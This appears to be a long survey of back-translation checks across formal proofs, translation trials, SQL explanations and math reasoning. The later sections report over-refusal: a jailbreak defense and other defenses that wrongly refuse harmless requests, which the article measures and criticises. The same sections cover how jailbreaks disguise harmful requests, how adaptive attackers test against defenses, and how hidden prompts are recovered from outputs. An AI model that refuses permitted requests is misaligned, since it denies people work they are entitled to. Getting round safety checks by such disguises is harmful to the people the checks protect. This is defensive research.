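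No such list can exist. The zeros described by the formula approach the real axis, and each has a mirror image with *x* and *y* swapped. The formula puts the hundredth zero near 20 + 0.07*i*, so there is another near 0.07 + 20*i*. Later zeros have mirror images with even smaller real parts. There is no smallest real part, so the list can't have a first entry.

The Lean statement therefore assumed something impossible, which made its conclusion provable regardless of where the zeros are. Lean accepted the proof, and the statement passed as faithful under the back-translation check, direct inspection and all the competing methods in the study. Only the vacuity check flagged it, but Mei and Douglas designed that check because a review of the proof had already uncovered this mistake.

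A round trip could have caught the error without any proof. "Increasing real part" and "increasing absolute value" differ in plain English, so either the back-translation lost the difference or the judge overlooked it.

#### A false statement translated faithfully

In the second case, the Lean statement was faithful but the source was wrong. The source, from a 400-statement release of Beyond Compilation, claimed that a certain error is always at most a constant *C* times a power of |*z*|. For the function *e*ᶻ, one case of this claim is:

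```
|z| ≤ C·|z|²     for every z with |z| ≤ 1
```

*C* must be at least 100 when *z* is 0.01 and at least 1,000 when *z* is 0.001. No constant works for every *z*, so the claim is false.

The numerical check found this counterexample, but back-translation and all the other methods accepted the statement. Acceptance is correct for a round-trip check, because the output means the same thing as the request. But someone formalizing a textbook presumably wants true theorems, and comparing the request with its reconstruction can't reveal that the request is false.

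The project also found misprints in three equations in the official reference, which its editors have since corrected.

#### What experts found when they reviewed the alarms

Mei and Douglas ran their checks on three outside collections. Experts then reviewed the flagged statements that were labeled correct in the collections. RLM25, which comes from six research-level formalization projects, has no labels, so the researchers treated all its statements as correct. In the table, "Semantic" means back-translation combined with direct inspection.

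| Collection | Check | Translation errors | Source errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beyond Compilation | Semantic | 15 | 12 | 25 |
| Beyond Compilation | Numerical | 8 | 37 | 0 |
| ProofNet | Semantic | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| ProofNet | Numerical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RLM25 | Semantic | 184 | 21 | 143 |
| RLM25 | Numerical | 7 | 0 | 4 |

On RLM25, 59% of the semantic alarms in the table identified a real defect. On ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate problems, only 11% did. Another team had already audited ProofNet's labels, so few errors remained among the statements labeled correct. Numerical alarms were more reliable, but the numerical check works only for statements that a program can evaluate at sample points.

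These expert-reviewed figures don't show what the round trip contributed, because they combine its results with those of direct inspection. A partial breakdown covers 271 statements from the library project itself. One column, labeled only "B", appears to give the results for back-translation. If so, back-translation flagged 152 of 160 deliberately altered statements (95%), while GPT-5.5 flagged 155 by judging the pairs directly.

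Back-translation and the direct judge differed most on the 12 statements that had lost part of the source. The direct judge flagged all 12, while back-translation flagged only 7. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in Sun and colleagues' tests.

The breakdown also shows that the verdicts are somewhat unstable. Back-translation flagged 9 of 40 library statements and 12 of 40 copies that differed only in their variable names, so renaming variables must have changed at least three verdicts. Most of these flags were false alarms, since 38 of the statements in each group were correct. The direct judge flagged 8 of the library statements and 7 of the copies. Back-translation cost 6.5 cents per statement, compared with 3.6 cents for the direct judge.

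On the full set of 471 library statements, the combined checks caught 98% of the errors, while the direct judge caught 90%. But the combined checks also rejected 45% of the correct statements, and the direct judge rejected 18%. If a model misread 20% of requests, about 0.8% of the outputs accepted by the combined checks would be wrong, compared with 2.9% for the direct judge. Mei and Douglas accept the extra false alarms because another model can review them before they reach an expert.

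The test also favors their system. Of the 289 incorrect statements, 76 were included because the numerical or vacuity check had already found an error in them.

### Specifications for programs

The group Midspiral released the tool claimcheck in February 2026. The announcement, *New open tool* by fernanda, distinguishes proving that code meets a guarantee from making sure the guarantee is the one the user wanted. Claimcheck addresses the second problem.

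A person or coding agent writes a Dafny lemma and claims that it covers a requirement. According to Socket's page for the tool, the default version, which did best in the test described earlier, has Claude Haiku describe the lemma without seeing the requirement, then has Claude Sonnet compare that description with the requirement. The tool then marks the claim as "confirmed" or "disputed".

A related tool, *lemmascript-claimcheck*, checks the formal conditions attached to a function against a plain-English description. In one example from its documentation, the description is that the function clamps a number *x* to the range from `lo` to `hi` and never returns anything outside that range. In ordinary notation, the formal conditions are:

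```
requires:     lo ≤ hi
guarantees:   lo ≤ result ≤ hi
```

Clamping a number means leaving it alone if it is already in the range and otherwise moving it to the nearest end. The formal conditions guarantee only that the result is in the range, so a function that always returned `lo` would satisfy them. An accurate reconstruction would be "the result is between lo and hi", which matches the second half of the description. To catch the error, the judge would have to notice that the reconstruction leaves out "clamps x".

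## Trials in which people read the reconstruction

In most of the studies so far, a program or a hired rater compared the request with its reconstruction. In everyday use, the person who made the request usually makes this comparison, and must decide whether to rely on an output they can't read. They know what they meant, but they may read in a hurry or take a clumsy back-translation as a sign of a bad translation. Researchers have tested how well people judge translations and database queries from their reconstructions.

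### Rewording a message until it comes back right

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) studied 52 people who had to write to readers of Czech or Estonian, languages the writers didn't know. Participants could reword their English and see the translation change. The researchers tested three aids: a back-translation, an automatic estimate of the translation's quality, and suggested paraphrases of the English.

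Back-translation raised participants' confidence in the result by 0.6 points but didn't significantly improve the translations. When participants used it to reword a message, the translation fit the new English better, but the new English had drifted from the original message.

Suppose a hotel guest writes, "The shower has been dripping since we changed rooms," and the reconstruction comes back garbled. The guest tries "The shower is broken," which comes back word for word. The hotel now receives an accurate translation of a message that leaves out the dripping and the change of rooms. The check compares the reconstruction only with the latest request, so only the guest can notice that the request no longer expresses the intent, and a guest who has just seen the two sentences match may stop looking for problems.

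Some of those translations were presumably good, so greater confidence isn't always a mistake. To test whether back-translation makes people confident about the good ones, researchers need to give participants fixed translations of known quality and have them make a decision about each.

### Discharge instructions in Chinese

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports such a trial with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The trial used 28 sentences from six real emergency-department discharge notes, translated into Chinese by Google Translate. For each sentence, the physicians said whether they would give the translation to a patient who read only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

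The physicians first judged the sentences without help, then judged them again with it. Thirty-five physicians, chosen at random, saw Google's back-translation. The other 30 saw a quality label from a model that scores translations without a human reference translation. The label marked the translation as consistent in meaning with the original, as keeping most of the meaning, or as keeping only some of it. Three bilingual physicians had already judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and had rated the clinical risk of each.

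The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. A right decision adds the physician's confidence to the score and a wrong one subtracts it:

```
score = average of (+c/5 if right, −c/5 if wrong)      c = confidence, 1 to 5
```

The published averages appear to be percentages, where 100 would mean that physicians were always right and fully confident, and 0 would mean that their right and wrong decisions cancelled out. Physicians who saw the quality label improved from 11.2 to 19.6. Those who saw the back-translation showed no real change, going from 7.9 to 8.6.

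The results for individual sentences look very different. The table shows the percentage of physicians who made the right decision on each of seven sentences the researchers picked.

| Sentence, shortened | Clinical risk | Back-translation | Quality label |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| You fainted because of a "vasovagal response" | Moderate | 80 | 23 |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated today | Moderate | 89 | 40 |
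| Avoid NSAIDs (ibuprofen, naproxen) and aspirin | Mild | 31 | 23 |
| You may take norco, but do not drink or drive | Moderate | 71 | 43 |
| The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee | High | 91 | 37 |
| Take doxycycline twice and Keflex four times a day | High | 94 | 53 |
| Resume two epilepsy drugs and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97 | 80 |

Across all the sentences with at least moderate risk, the back-translation group made significantly more right decisions.

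#### How both results can be true

Physicians with the quality label scored higher on adequate translations than physicians with the back-translation, but lower on inadequate ones. In an overall score, catching more bad translations can be offset by rejecting more good ones.

Here is an invented example with the trial's mix of sentences, in which every decision is fully confident:

| | Good translations accepted, of 15 | Bad translations withheld, of 13 | Right decisions, of 28 |
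|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without help | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| With back-translation | 6 | 9 | 15 |

The overall score is the same in both rows, but in one of them five more bad translations and five more good ones are withheld from patients. These changes cancel out in the score, though a physician might not weigh them equally. Withholding a good sentence about drinking fluids leaves the patient with less in writing, while handing over a bad sentence about epilepsy drugs could kill someone.

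The trade-off would look worse in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose sentences likely to be mistranslated. An earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite found a risk of significant harm in only 8% of Google's Chinese translations of discharge instructions. If those were the only bad translations and the invented rates held, then for every 100 sentences, back-translation would catch about 3 more bad translations and cause physicians to withhold about 31 more good ones.

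Much of the quality label's trouble came from its middle grade, which meant that a translation kept most of the original meaning. Of the nine translations with at least moderate risk, the label rated two as consistent with the original, five as keeping most of the meaning, and two as keeping some of it. Both high-risk sentences got the middle grade. Only 37% of the physicians shown the label withheld one of them, and 53% withheld the other. The middle grade can reassure a reader who doesn't know that the missing part is the dose. A back-translation shows what has changed, so a physician can judge whether it matters.

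#### Where back-translation failed

Both groups did poorly on the warning about painkillers, and only 31% were right after reading the back-translation. The table gives the warning's risk rating but not whether the bilingual physicians judged the translation adequate, so either of two explanations is possible. The Chinese may have been wrong while the English back-translation looked right, or the Chinese may have been acceptable but the English so clumsy that physicians doubted the translation.

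Clumsy English was certainly a problem. One sentence told a patient that they had been in the hospital because they passed out after an IV was placed. It came back as "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." Chinese verbs don't change form to show tense, so translating back into English meant guessing it, and a wrong tense is weak evidence of a mistake in the Chinese.

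Afterwards, physicians in the back-translation group rated their confidence in using Google Translate at work at 1.6 out of 5, while the other group rated its confidence in the quality-label system at 2.6. Zouhar and colleagues, however, found that back-translation raised confidence. The writers in their study could keep rewording and ended with a reconstruction they liked, which the physicians couldn't do.

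### Is this safe to share with a neighbor?

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with three other kinds of help. They recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish and analyzed the answers of 72. Each participant imagined reading COVID-19 advice in English and wanting to pass on a Spanish translation to a neighbor. For 20 translations, they chose between "Safe to share as-is" and "Needs bilingual review before sharing", first without help and then with one of these:

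- **Error highlights:** colored marks on the Spanish words that a model considered wrong.
- **A written explanation:** one or two sentences from Llama 3 70B, a language model, on the quality of the translation.
- **Back-translation:** Google Translate's English version of the Spanish.
- **A question-and-answer table:** questions about the original text, with one set of answers taken from the original and another from the back-translation.

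Five bilingual annotators had supplied the right answers, and the researchers kept 10 safe and 10 unsafe translations on which the annotators largely agreed. The next table shows the results for safe and unsafe translations separately. Its last column uses the earlier formula for accepted outputs, assuming that 20% of translations are unsafe.

| Help | Safe translations accepted (%) | Unsafe translations rejected (%) | Accepted translations that would be unsafe (%) |
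|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 73.3 | 50.9 | 14 |
| Error highlights | 75.3 | 54.6 | 13 |
| Written explanation | 70.9 | 68.1 | 10 |
| Back-translation | 80.5 | 62.2 | 11 |
| Question-and-answer table | 84.8 | 68.7 | 8 |

Even with the best kind of help, participants approved nearly a third of the unsafe translations. With back-translation, they approved 38%.

The question-and-answer table gave the highest overall accuracy, at 76.5%, compared with 71.6% for back-translation. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the group with the tables had also done better before getting any help. Counting how many of each group's 360 decisions changed gives a fairer comparison.

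| Help | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions spoiled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Error highlights | 59.3 | 64.7 | 52 | 36 |
| Written explanation | 63.4 | 69.3 | 69 | 48 |
| Back-translation | 60.3 | 71.6 | 68 | 26 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9 | 76.5 | 68 | 28 |

Three of the four kinds of help corrected almost the same number of mistakes. The written explanation did worse overall because it led people to abandon more right answers. Participants still rated it as helpful as the back-translation and the tables. Someone who can't read Spanish can't check a model's claim that a Spanish phrase is wrong, but can compare two English sentences and disagree with the implied verdict.

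Error highlights barely helped because they marked words the participants couldn't read. Their five-point gain wasn't statistically significant, but it can serve as a rough control, since the trial had no group that only looked at each translation a second time. Part of each gain may therefore come from the second look.

#### Why the results were better than the physicians'

The back-translation group in this trial improved from about 19 to 39 on the same scale used for the physicians. Based on the counts of changed decisions, the group's acceptance of safe translations rose from 69% to 81%, and its rejection of unsafe ones rose from 51% to 62%.

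The way the researchers made the errors probably explains part of the difference. They had GPT-4o insert mistakes into human translations. Google Translate produced the back-translations but not the Spanish, so a shared error was very unlikely. In the physicians' trial, Google Translate made the original mistakes and then translated its own output back, which is closer to what happens when someone presses the button that swaps the two languages.

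The text surrounding each planted error was also good Spanish, so most of it would translate back into good English and the error would stand out. Six of the ten unsafe translations changed the meaning of a word or phrase, which is easier to notice than an omission. Spanish shares many words with English, which may be why participants did better than chance before they had any help.

### How the question-and-answer tables work

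The tables come from *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a method for checking translations automatically. GPT-4o lists the separate facts in the original sentence, and a classifier discards any that the sentence contradicts. Llama 3 writes questions about the remaining facts, then answers each one twice, first from the original alone and then from the back-translation alone.

Take the sentence "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold," and suppose the Spanish says that the symptoms are severe. The table would look like this:

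| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of symptoms do some patients have? | Very mild symptoms | Severe symptoms |
| What are the symptoms similar to? | A cold | A cold |

In the trial, matching answers appeared in orange and different ones in blue. With the colors, readers don't have to search two long sentences for one changed word. One participant reported rechecking a phrase whenever its answer was blue.

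The table still depends on the back-translation. If the translation wrongly says "severe" and the back-translation restores the original "mild", both answers match and the table doesn't show the error. Ki and colleagues argue that a high-quality backward system is unlikely to hide errors and at worst makes the check too cautious. But in evidence from machine translation, better backward systems sometimes repaired more errors. Ki and colleagues also tried answering the questions directly from the foreign text, which would avoid the problem, but those answers were less useful for separating minor errors from serious ones.

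The questions add a weakness because they come from the original, so none of them is about anything the translation has added. An addition shows up only if it appears in an answer. If "Take two tablets" became "Take two tablets with wine", the answer to "How many tablets should I take?" would still be two. The method also had trouble with changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small".

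Its scores reflected the severity of an error much less clearly for real mistakes than for planted ones. The score measures how many words the paired answers share, from 0 to 1. With planted errors, it averaged 0.82 for a misspelling and 0.50 for a changed meaning. On machine translations of biomedical texts, it was 0.74 for translations without even a minor error and 0.69 for those with a critical one. That small gap would make it hard to judge a single translation by its score.

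Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision to accept or reject these biomedical translations, without human participants. Their method agreed with professional translators' ratings 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a score based on the similarity between the original and the back-translation.

However, the simulation also included a simple rule that rejected a translation only when more than five answers were mismatched. This rule was right 74.19% of the time. The method asked an average of only 3.4 questions per translation, so the rule must have rejected very few. Accepting every translation would probably have been right about 74% of the time too, which leaves little room for the method to have helped. The trial with people is better evidence for the tables than this simulation is.

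### Adding a reader who knows both languages

Questionnaire researchers have used back-translation longer than anyone else, and they increasingly treat it as one step among several. *The TRAPD approach as a method for questionnaire translation* (2023) calls it the most popular way to check a translated questionnaire. The paper adds that the International Test Commission, which publishes guidelines for translating tests, lists shortcomings of using back-translation alone and recommends combining methods.

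One shortcoming is that a correctly translated question may still not convey the intended meaning in another culture, as *Bridging language barriers in developing valid health policy research tools* (2023) points out in describing the translation of a health-policy questionnaire. The paper suggests having a committee from several disciplines compare the original directly with the translation. The committee can catch a shared error because it reads the translation itself.

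Experts still recommend back-translation, though. *A checklist for translating and adapting questionnaires (CTAQ) in healthcare research* (2025) reports how a panel of experts rated possible steps. The average rating was 4.58 for comparing the original side by side with the back-translation, 4.53 for keeping the original from the back-translators, and 4.05 for an optional procedure that includes two independent translations, a blind back-translation and a test with patients. These ratings measure expert opinion, not how many errors each step finds.

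A person with a phone and a Spanish-speaking neighbor has no committee but may be able to find one bilingual reader for a few doubtful sentences. That is why the second option in the neighbor trial was "Needs bilingual review" rather than "Don't share". If a reviewer is easy to reach, a false alarm does little harm, and the physicians' habit of rejecting too much becomes more acceptable.

### Explanations of database queries

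For a database query, the reconstruction can come from fixed rules instead of a language model. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, built a system called STEPS that splits a query into clauses, puts them in the order the database carries them out, and translates each with a rule. For the shop manager's faulty query from the beginning, such an explanation might read:

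```
First query
1. In table orders.
2. Keep the records where the order date is between 1 March and 31 March 2026.
3. Return the customer ID.
```

Second query
1. In table customers.
2. Keep the records where the ID is not in the result of the first query.
3. Return the name.
```

This is accurate, but nobody would phrase a request this way. To see the error, the manager has to combine the two parts and realize that a customer who ordered in July would still be on the list.

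In STEPS, a user who finds a wrong step can rewrite it in plain English, and the system regenerates only that part of the query. Tian and colleagues compared STEPS with two earlier tools: MISP, which asks the user multiple-choice questions, and DIY, which offers drop-down menus for changing parts of the query. The 24 participants, ten of whom had never used SQL, had ten minutes with each tool to complete eight tasks.

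| Tool | Tasks completed | Completed correctly | Share of completed tasks that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |

In a separate simulation, a program that found every wrong step and described the correction reached about 98% accuracy with STEPS. The human participants had less time and different tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap suggests that readers often miss errors or fail to fix them even when the explanation is accurate.

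The study doesn't separate the effects of reading and editing. STEPS users could understand a query and change any part of it, while DIY users couldn't add a missing clause through its menus. The STEPS tutorial also took longer, six minutes compared with two for DIY and three for MISP.

#### Confident and wrong

*SQLucid*, the successor to STEPS, links each phrase of the explanation to the data it refers to and shows the result of every step. In a study with 30 people, 85% of the queries they completed were correct. The model's first attempt was correct in 48% of tasks, so people caught and fixed roughly seven in ten of its mistakes. Their confidence in the final queries averaged 6.42 out of 7, although 15% of those queries were wrong.

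A smaller test with eight people removed the added features. Completed queries were correct 81.6% of the time with the text explanation alone and 84.3% of the time with all the features. That difference is too small to mean much with so few people. But participants were most confident with all the features, so confidence may again have risen more than accuracy.

An example from the SQLucid paper shows how a careful reader can stop too soon. Alice, an imaginary social scientist, asks which airport had the most flights to the top destination in the first quarter of 2022. The query finds the most popular destination using only January and doesn't filter by year. Alice spots this in the explanation, corrects the months, adds the year and accepts the new answer.

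But her corrections apply only to the choice of destination. The second half of the query, which picks the airport, still counts flights from every period in the database. That is one reading of her question, but if she wanted the airport with the most flights in that quarter, the answer could be wrong. To catch the error, she would have to notice that the explanation has no step limiting the airport's flight count to that quarter.

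#### Finding an error and fixing it

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) reports a study in which 26 participants tried to repair queries that models had got wrong, with DIY's step-by-step explanations, a diagram of the query, the MISP chatbot, or no special help. They succeeded 56% of the time with the explanations, 60% with the diagram, 53% with the chatbot, and 55% without help. None of these differences was statistically significant.

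Participants still preferred the explanations. Half ranked that tool the most useful, and none ranked it last. Most found it effective for locating an error, but half said it didn't help them repair one, because the menus could only replace one item with another. This fits the results for STEPS and SQLucid, where readers could rewrite the faulty step.

The comparison may also understate the benefit of the explanations. When participants ignored the tool they were offered, the researchers counted the task as done without help. Novices used the explanations in 86% of cases, but experienced SQL users did so only about half the time. This added extra expert work to the group without help, which could hide a benefit for beginners.

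Every query in that study was wrong, so it couldn't measure how often an explanation leads someone to reject a correct query. In the SQLucid study, the first query was correct in 48% of tasks. Participants left the explanation unedited in those tasks, so they seem to have rarely rejected correct queries.

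## Inferring the request from a finished answer

A database query has to contain every condition in the request to return the right rows, but an ordinary answer can leave those conditions out. If the shop manager asks an assistant which customers to write to and it replies "Ana and Ben", nobody could infer "customers who have not ordered since March" from those names. A difference between the request and its reconstruction may therefore mean only that the answer left out part of the request.

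### How much of a request an answer reveals

*Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024), a paper on recovering hidden prompts, illustrates how a finished answer can omit part of the request. It gives several answers to one unknown question, including "The correct answer is: Coal" and "The correct answer is (D) Coal". Together they suggest a multiple-choice question with coal as the fourth option, but they don't show what the question asked.

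A prompt is easier to recover with several outputs or the model's next-word probabilities. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) recovers prompts from as few as five outputs, though it does worse when the outputs are short or uninformative. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) found that the probabilities a model assigns to its next word reveal a surprising amount about the text before it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used these probabilities over several steps and raised the rate of exact recovery in one case from 17% to 60%. Someone checking a single finished answer usually has neither the extra outputs nor the probabilities.

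Different requests can also lead to the same answer. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to infer the prompt from a response. For one response, it can produce many different prompts that all lead the original model to respond similarly. A reconstruction therefore shows, at best, one request that fits the answer.

*InterrogateLLM* (2024) uses reconstruction to detect made-up answers. A model reconstructs the question from the answer several times, and low embedding similarity to the original question counts as a warning. This check can miss a wrong answer that reveals the question, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". It can also flag the correct answer, "Canberra", because that could answer many questions. *CHORD* (2026) tests this method against its own. For code and tool use, it changes the method's instructions so that the model reconstructs the user's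 objective instead of the wording, which the output usually doesn't reveal.

### Rebuilding a math problem from its solution

A worked solution reveals more about the problem than a bare answer does, because each step uses some of the problem's numbers. *RCoT*, short for Reversing Chain-of-Thought (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), used this to check whether a model had understood an arithmetic problem. A chain of thought is the model's written working.

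In one of their problems, Mary has 2 potted plants on each of 40 window ledges, received 18 more yesterday, and will give away one from each ledge. ChatGPT calculated 80 − 40 = 40, forgetting the 18 new plants. The method has four steps:

1. The model reconstructs the problem from its solution. Here, the reconstruction mentions the ledges and the gifts but no new plants.
2. It splits the original and the reconstruction into lists of conditions.
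3. It checks whether each condition in one list follows from the other list, and whether both problems ask the same question.
4. If it finds a difference, it receives a message that the solution is wrong, with the reasons, and tries again.

A condition found only in the original problem suggests that the model overlooked it. If a condition appears only in the reconstruction, the model may have invented it, as when ChatGPT added a pound for packaging to boxes weighing 15 pounds. Comparing the original question with the reconstructed one catches misread questions. When asked how much junk mail a mailman should deliver to each block, ChatGPT gave the total for all 81 blocks, and the reconstructed question was also about the total.

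Xue and colleagues tested ChatGPT and the smaller LLaMA-13B-Chat on seven sets of problems. Their method raised accuracy by 1.1 to 5.0 percentage points for ChatGPT and by 0.7 to 4.7 for LLaMA when the prompt contained no worked examples. Current models solve nearly all such school problems, so these gains are now mainly of historical interest. The experiments that removed parts of the method are more useful. The table gives ChatGPT's percentage accuracy on three of the sets.

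| Version | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No check | 79.0 | 51.3 | 76.7 |
| Full RCoT | 82.0 | 55.5 | 79.6 |
| Without comparing the questions | 80.9 | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Without comparing the conditions | 80.1 | 53.5 | 78.1 |
| Without giving reasons | 80.0 | 52.3 | 78.9 |
| Telling the model to double-check every solution | 79.3 | 42.7 | 77.6 |
| Comparing the two problems as whole texts | 74.2 | 49.6 | 76.1 |

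Comparing the original problem and its reconstruction as whole texts gave lower accuracy than using no check. In one example, Rebecca has 9 eggs, 99 bananas and 27 marbles and wants to split the eggs into groups of 3. The reconstruction grouped all the items, which would make 45 groups instead of 3, but the whole-text comparison found no difference. Missing an error leaves the solution unchanged, so it can't lower accuracy. The comparison must also have rejected correct solutions, which the model then replaced with wrong ones.

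#### Which errors it found

Xue and colleagues also examined 100 problems that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly and counted how often RCoT found the reason.

| Type of error | Found | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overlooked condition | 5 | 6 |
| Invented condition | 16 | 31 |
| Misread question | 5 | 8 |
| Other, such as faulty calculation | 0 | 55 |

Among 100 wrong solutions, RCoT found 26 of the 45 misunderstandings (58%) and none of the other errors. Missing the other errors is reasonable for a check on understanding, since a solution can use every condition correctly and still get the multiplication wrong. We can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these results because none of the solutions were correct.

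The accuracy figures suggest that detection was RCoT's main weakness. ChatGPT reached 94.6% on GSM8K when people wrote the feedback. When the human feedback left out explanations, ChatGPT reached 86.3%, which was still higher than RCoT achieved with explanations.

RCoT also used an average of 1,831 tokens per problem, roughly ten times as many as a single solution. Writing 30 solutions and taking the most common answer used 5,615 tokens and averaged 83.5% across the seven sets. Combining three runs of RCoT used a similar number of tokens, 5,453, and averaged 84.5%, about one point higher.

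Newer methods can check a solution without reconstructing the problem. One part of *BiVerify* (2026) checks, in order, whether each claim follows from the problem and the claims already verified. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) describes a check that each stated condition, such as a coupon or a tax, was used where needed. It also notes that verification can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

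### Guessing the request behind a disguise

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some users disguise a request so that the model answers it anyway. Researchers call this jailbreaking. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, proposed a defense that ignores the user's wording and looks at what the model was persuaded to write:

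1. The target model, the one under protection, answers the request. If it refuses, the process ends.
2. A second model sees only the answer and guesses the request.
3. The target model receives the guess as a new request.
4. If it refuses the guess, the system refuses the original request. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer unchanged.

RCoT treats the request as the standard, so a mismatch counts against the solution. This defense treats the reconstruction as more reliable than the request, since the two should differ whenever someone is hiding their intent. The reconstructed request is usually in plain language, which makes a harmful one easier for the target model to recognize and refuse. The attacker can influence the answer used for the reconstruction, but has less control over it than over the original request.

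#### Defense rates

Wang and colleagues used 50 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed when an automated attacker kept revising how it disguised each request. In the last column, the attacker could test each attempt against the defense.

| Target model | No defense | Defense unknown to attacker | Attacker tests against defense |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 88 | 76 |
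| Llama-2-13B | 64 | 98 | 94 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8 | 94 | 56 |

The Vicuna results show how much the defense depends on the target model's own refusals, since Vicuna had no particular safety training. Even so, no other defense in the study stopped more than 12% of attacks in that last setting. The 56% comes from only 50 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 69%.

The defense stopped more than 90% of attacks that used other kinds of disguise, except in one set, where it stopped 70%. Stricter scoring accounts for part of the gap. For most attacks, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the response from 1 to 10, and any rating below 10 counted as a success for the defense. For the set with the 70% result, any rating above the minimum counted as a failure.

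The choice of second model made little difference, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some disguises may also hide the answer's meaning from that model.

#### Cost and wrongful refusals

The defense roughly doubled the time Vicuna took to answer a harmless prompt, from 41.6 to 86.9 seconds. Reading only the first 20 tokens of the response to the guessed request cut the time to 49.9 seconds, and the defense rate in that test fell only from 98% to 96%.

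In this setting, a false alarm is a wrongful refusal. Wang and colleagues didn't count these, but they had GPT-4 rate the quality of answers to 80 harmless prompts. With the defense, Vicuna's average fell from 6.80 to 6.34 out of 10. Because the defense either refuses or returns the original answer, nearly all of this drop should come from wrongful refusals. If each refusal received the lowest score, 1, the drop would correspond to about six refusals in 80 prompts (8%). The same calculation gives about one refusal each for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2.

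A filter had already removed some of Vicuna's wrongful refusals. It measures how well the guess explains the answer:

```
fit = average of log P(token of the answer | guess, earlier tokens)
```

If the average over the first 150 tokens is below −2.0, the system ignores the guess and releases the answer. Without the filter, Vicuna's quality score was 6.11, which would mean about ten wrongful refusals. The filter left the defense rate at 94% in the main test. A stricter threshold of −1.0 raised quality slightly, to 6.40, but lowered the defense rate to 90%. Ignoring poor guesses therefore protects innocent users from refusal but can let harmful answers through.

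The system recognizes refusals by searching a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but its list also includes the word "illegal". A helpful answer about whether it is illegal to park on a sidewalk could therefore count as a refusal.

#### Later evaluations

Later benchmarks don't establish how often this defense causes wrongful refusals. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes "BackTranslation" among 12 defenses and cites Wang and colleagues, but describes it as translating content across languages, so it may have tested a different method. Overall, it found that no defense was best for safety, cost and answer quality together.

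Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, tested 11 other defenses on six open models. The defenses wrongly refused harmless requests with sensitive wording more often than everyday ones, which suggests that the 80 prompts Wang and colleagues used may have been too easy. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, let through at most 8.5% of unsafe requests, compared with 7.5% to 31.5% without a defense, but with one model it refused more than half of the harmless requests with sensitive wording. Self-Paraphrase, which rewords the request, seldom refused harmless requests, but on five of the six models it let through more unsafe requests than got through without a defense.

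### When many requests fit one answer

For RCoT, the missing information can cause false alarms. A correct solution to Rebecca's problem is 9 ÷ 3 = 3, from which a model might reconstruct "How many groups of 3 can Rebecca make from 9 eggs?" The bananas and marbles are missing because the solution doesn't use them. The comparison could report them as overlooked, and RCoT would then give the model feedback that its correct solution was wrong.

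If an answer fits several possible requests, Wang and colleagues instruct the second model to give the most harmful one. They never test this instruction separately, but it should increase the defense's wrongful refusals. Suppose 990 homeowners ask how burglars choose houses, 10 burglars ask which houses are easiest to burgle, and the model tells them all that burglars look for unlit entrances and piled-up mail. The most likely request behind that answer is the homeowners', which is harmless, but the most harmful is the burglars'. If the second model gives the burglars' request and the target model refuses it, the 990 homeowners are turned away too.

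The risk grows with the number of requests that fit the answer. If each has an independent 2% chance of being refused, the target model would refuse a single random guess 2% of the time, but it would refuse the most harmful of ten about 18% of the time, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The filter doesn't solve this problem, because the burglar's request explains the answer well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a request given an answer depends on two things:

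```
P(request | answer)  ∝  P(answer | request) · P(request)
```

The filter measures only the first factor, so it ignores how rare the harmful request is. Including the second factor would let both the homeowners and the burglars through. A rule based only on the answer can't separate the two groups, because both received the same text.

The defense arguably doesn't need to distinguish a homeowner from a burglar, since the text is equally useful to a burglar whoever asked for it. On that view, the system should decide whether the answer is safe to release, and guessing the request does this only indirectly. Showing the second model the original request might help it recognize a homeowner, but a burglar can claim to be one, and the defense ignores the user's wording to avoid being misled by such claims.
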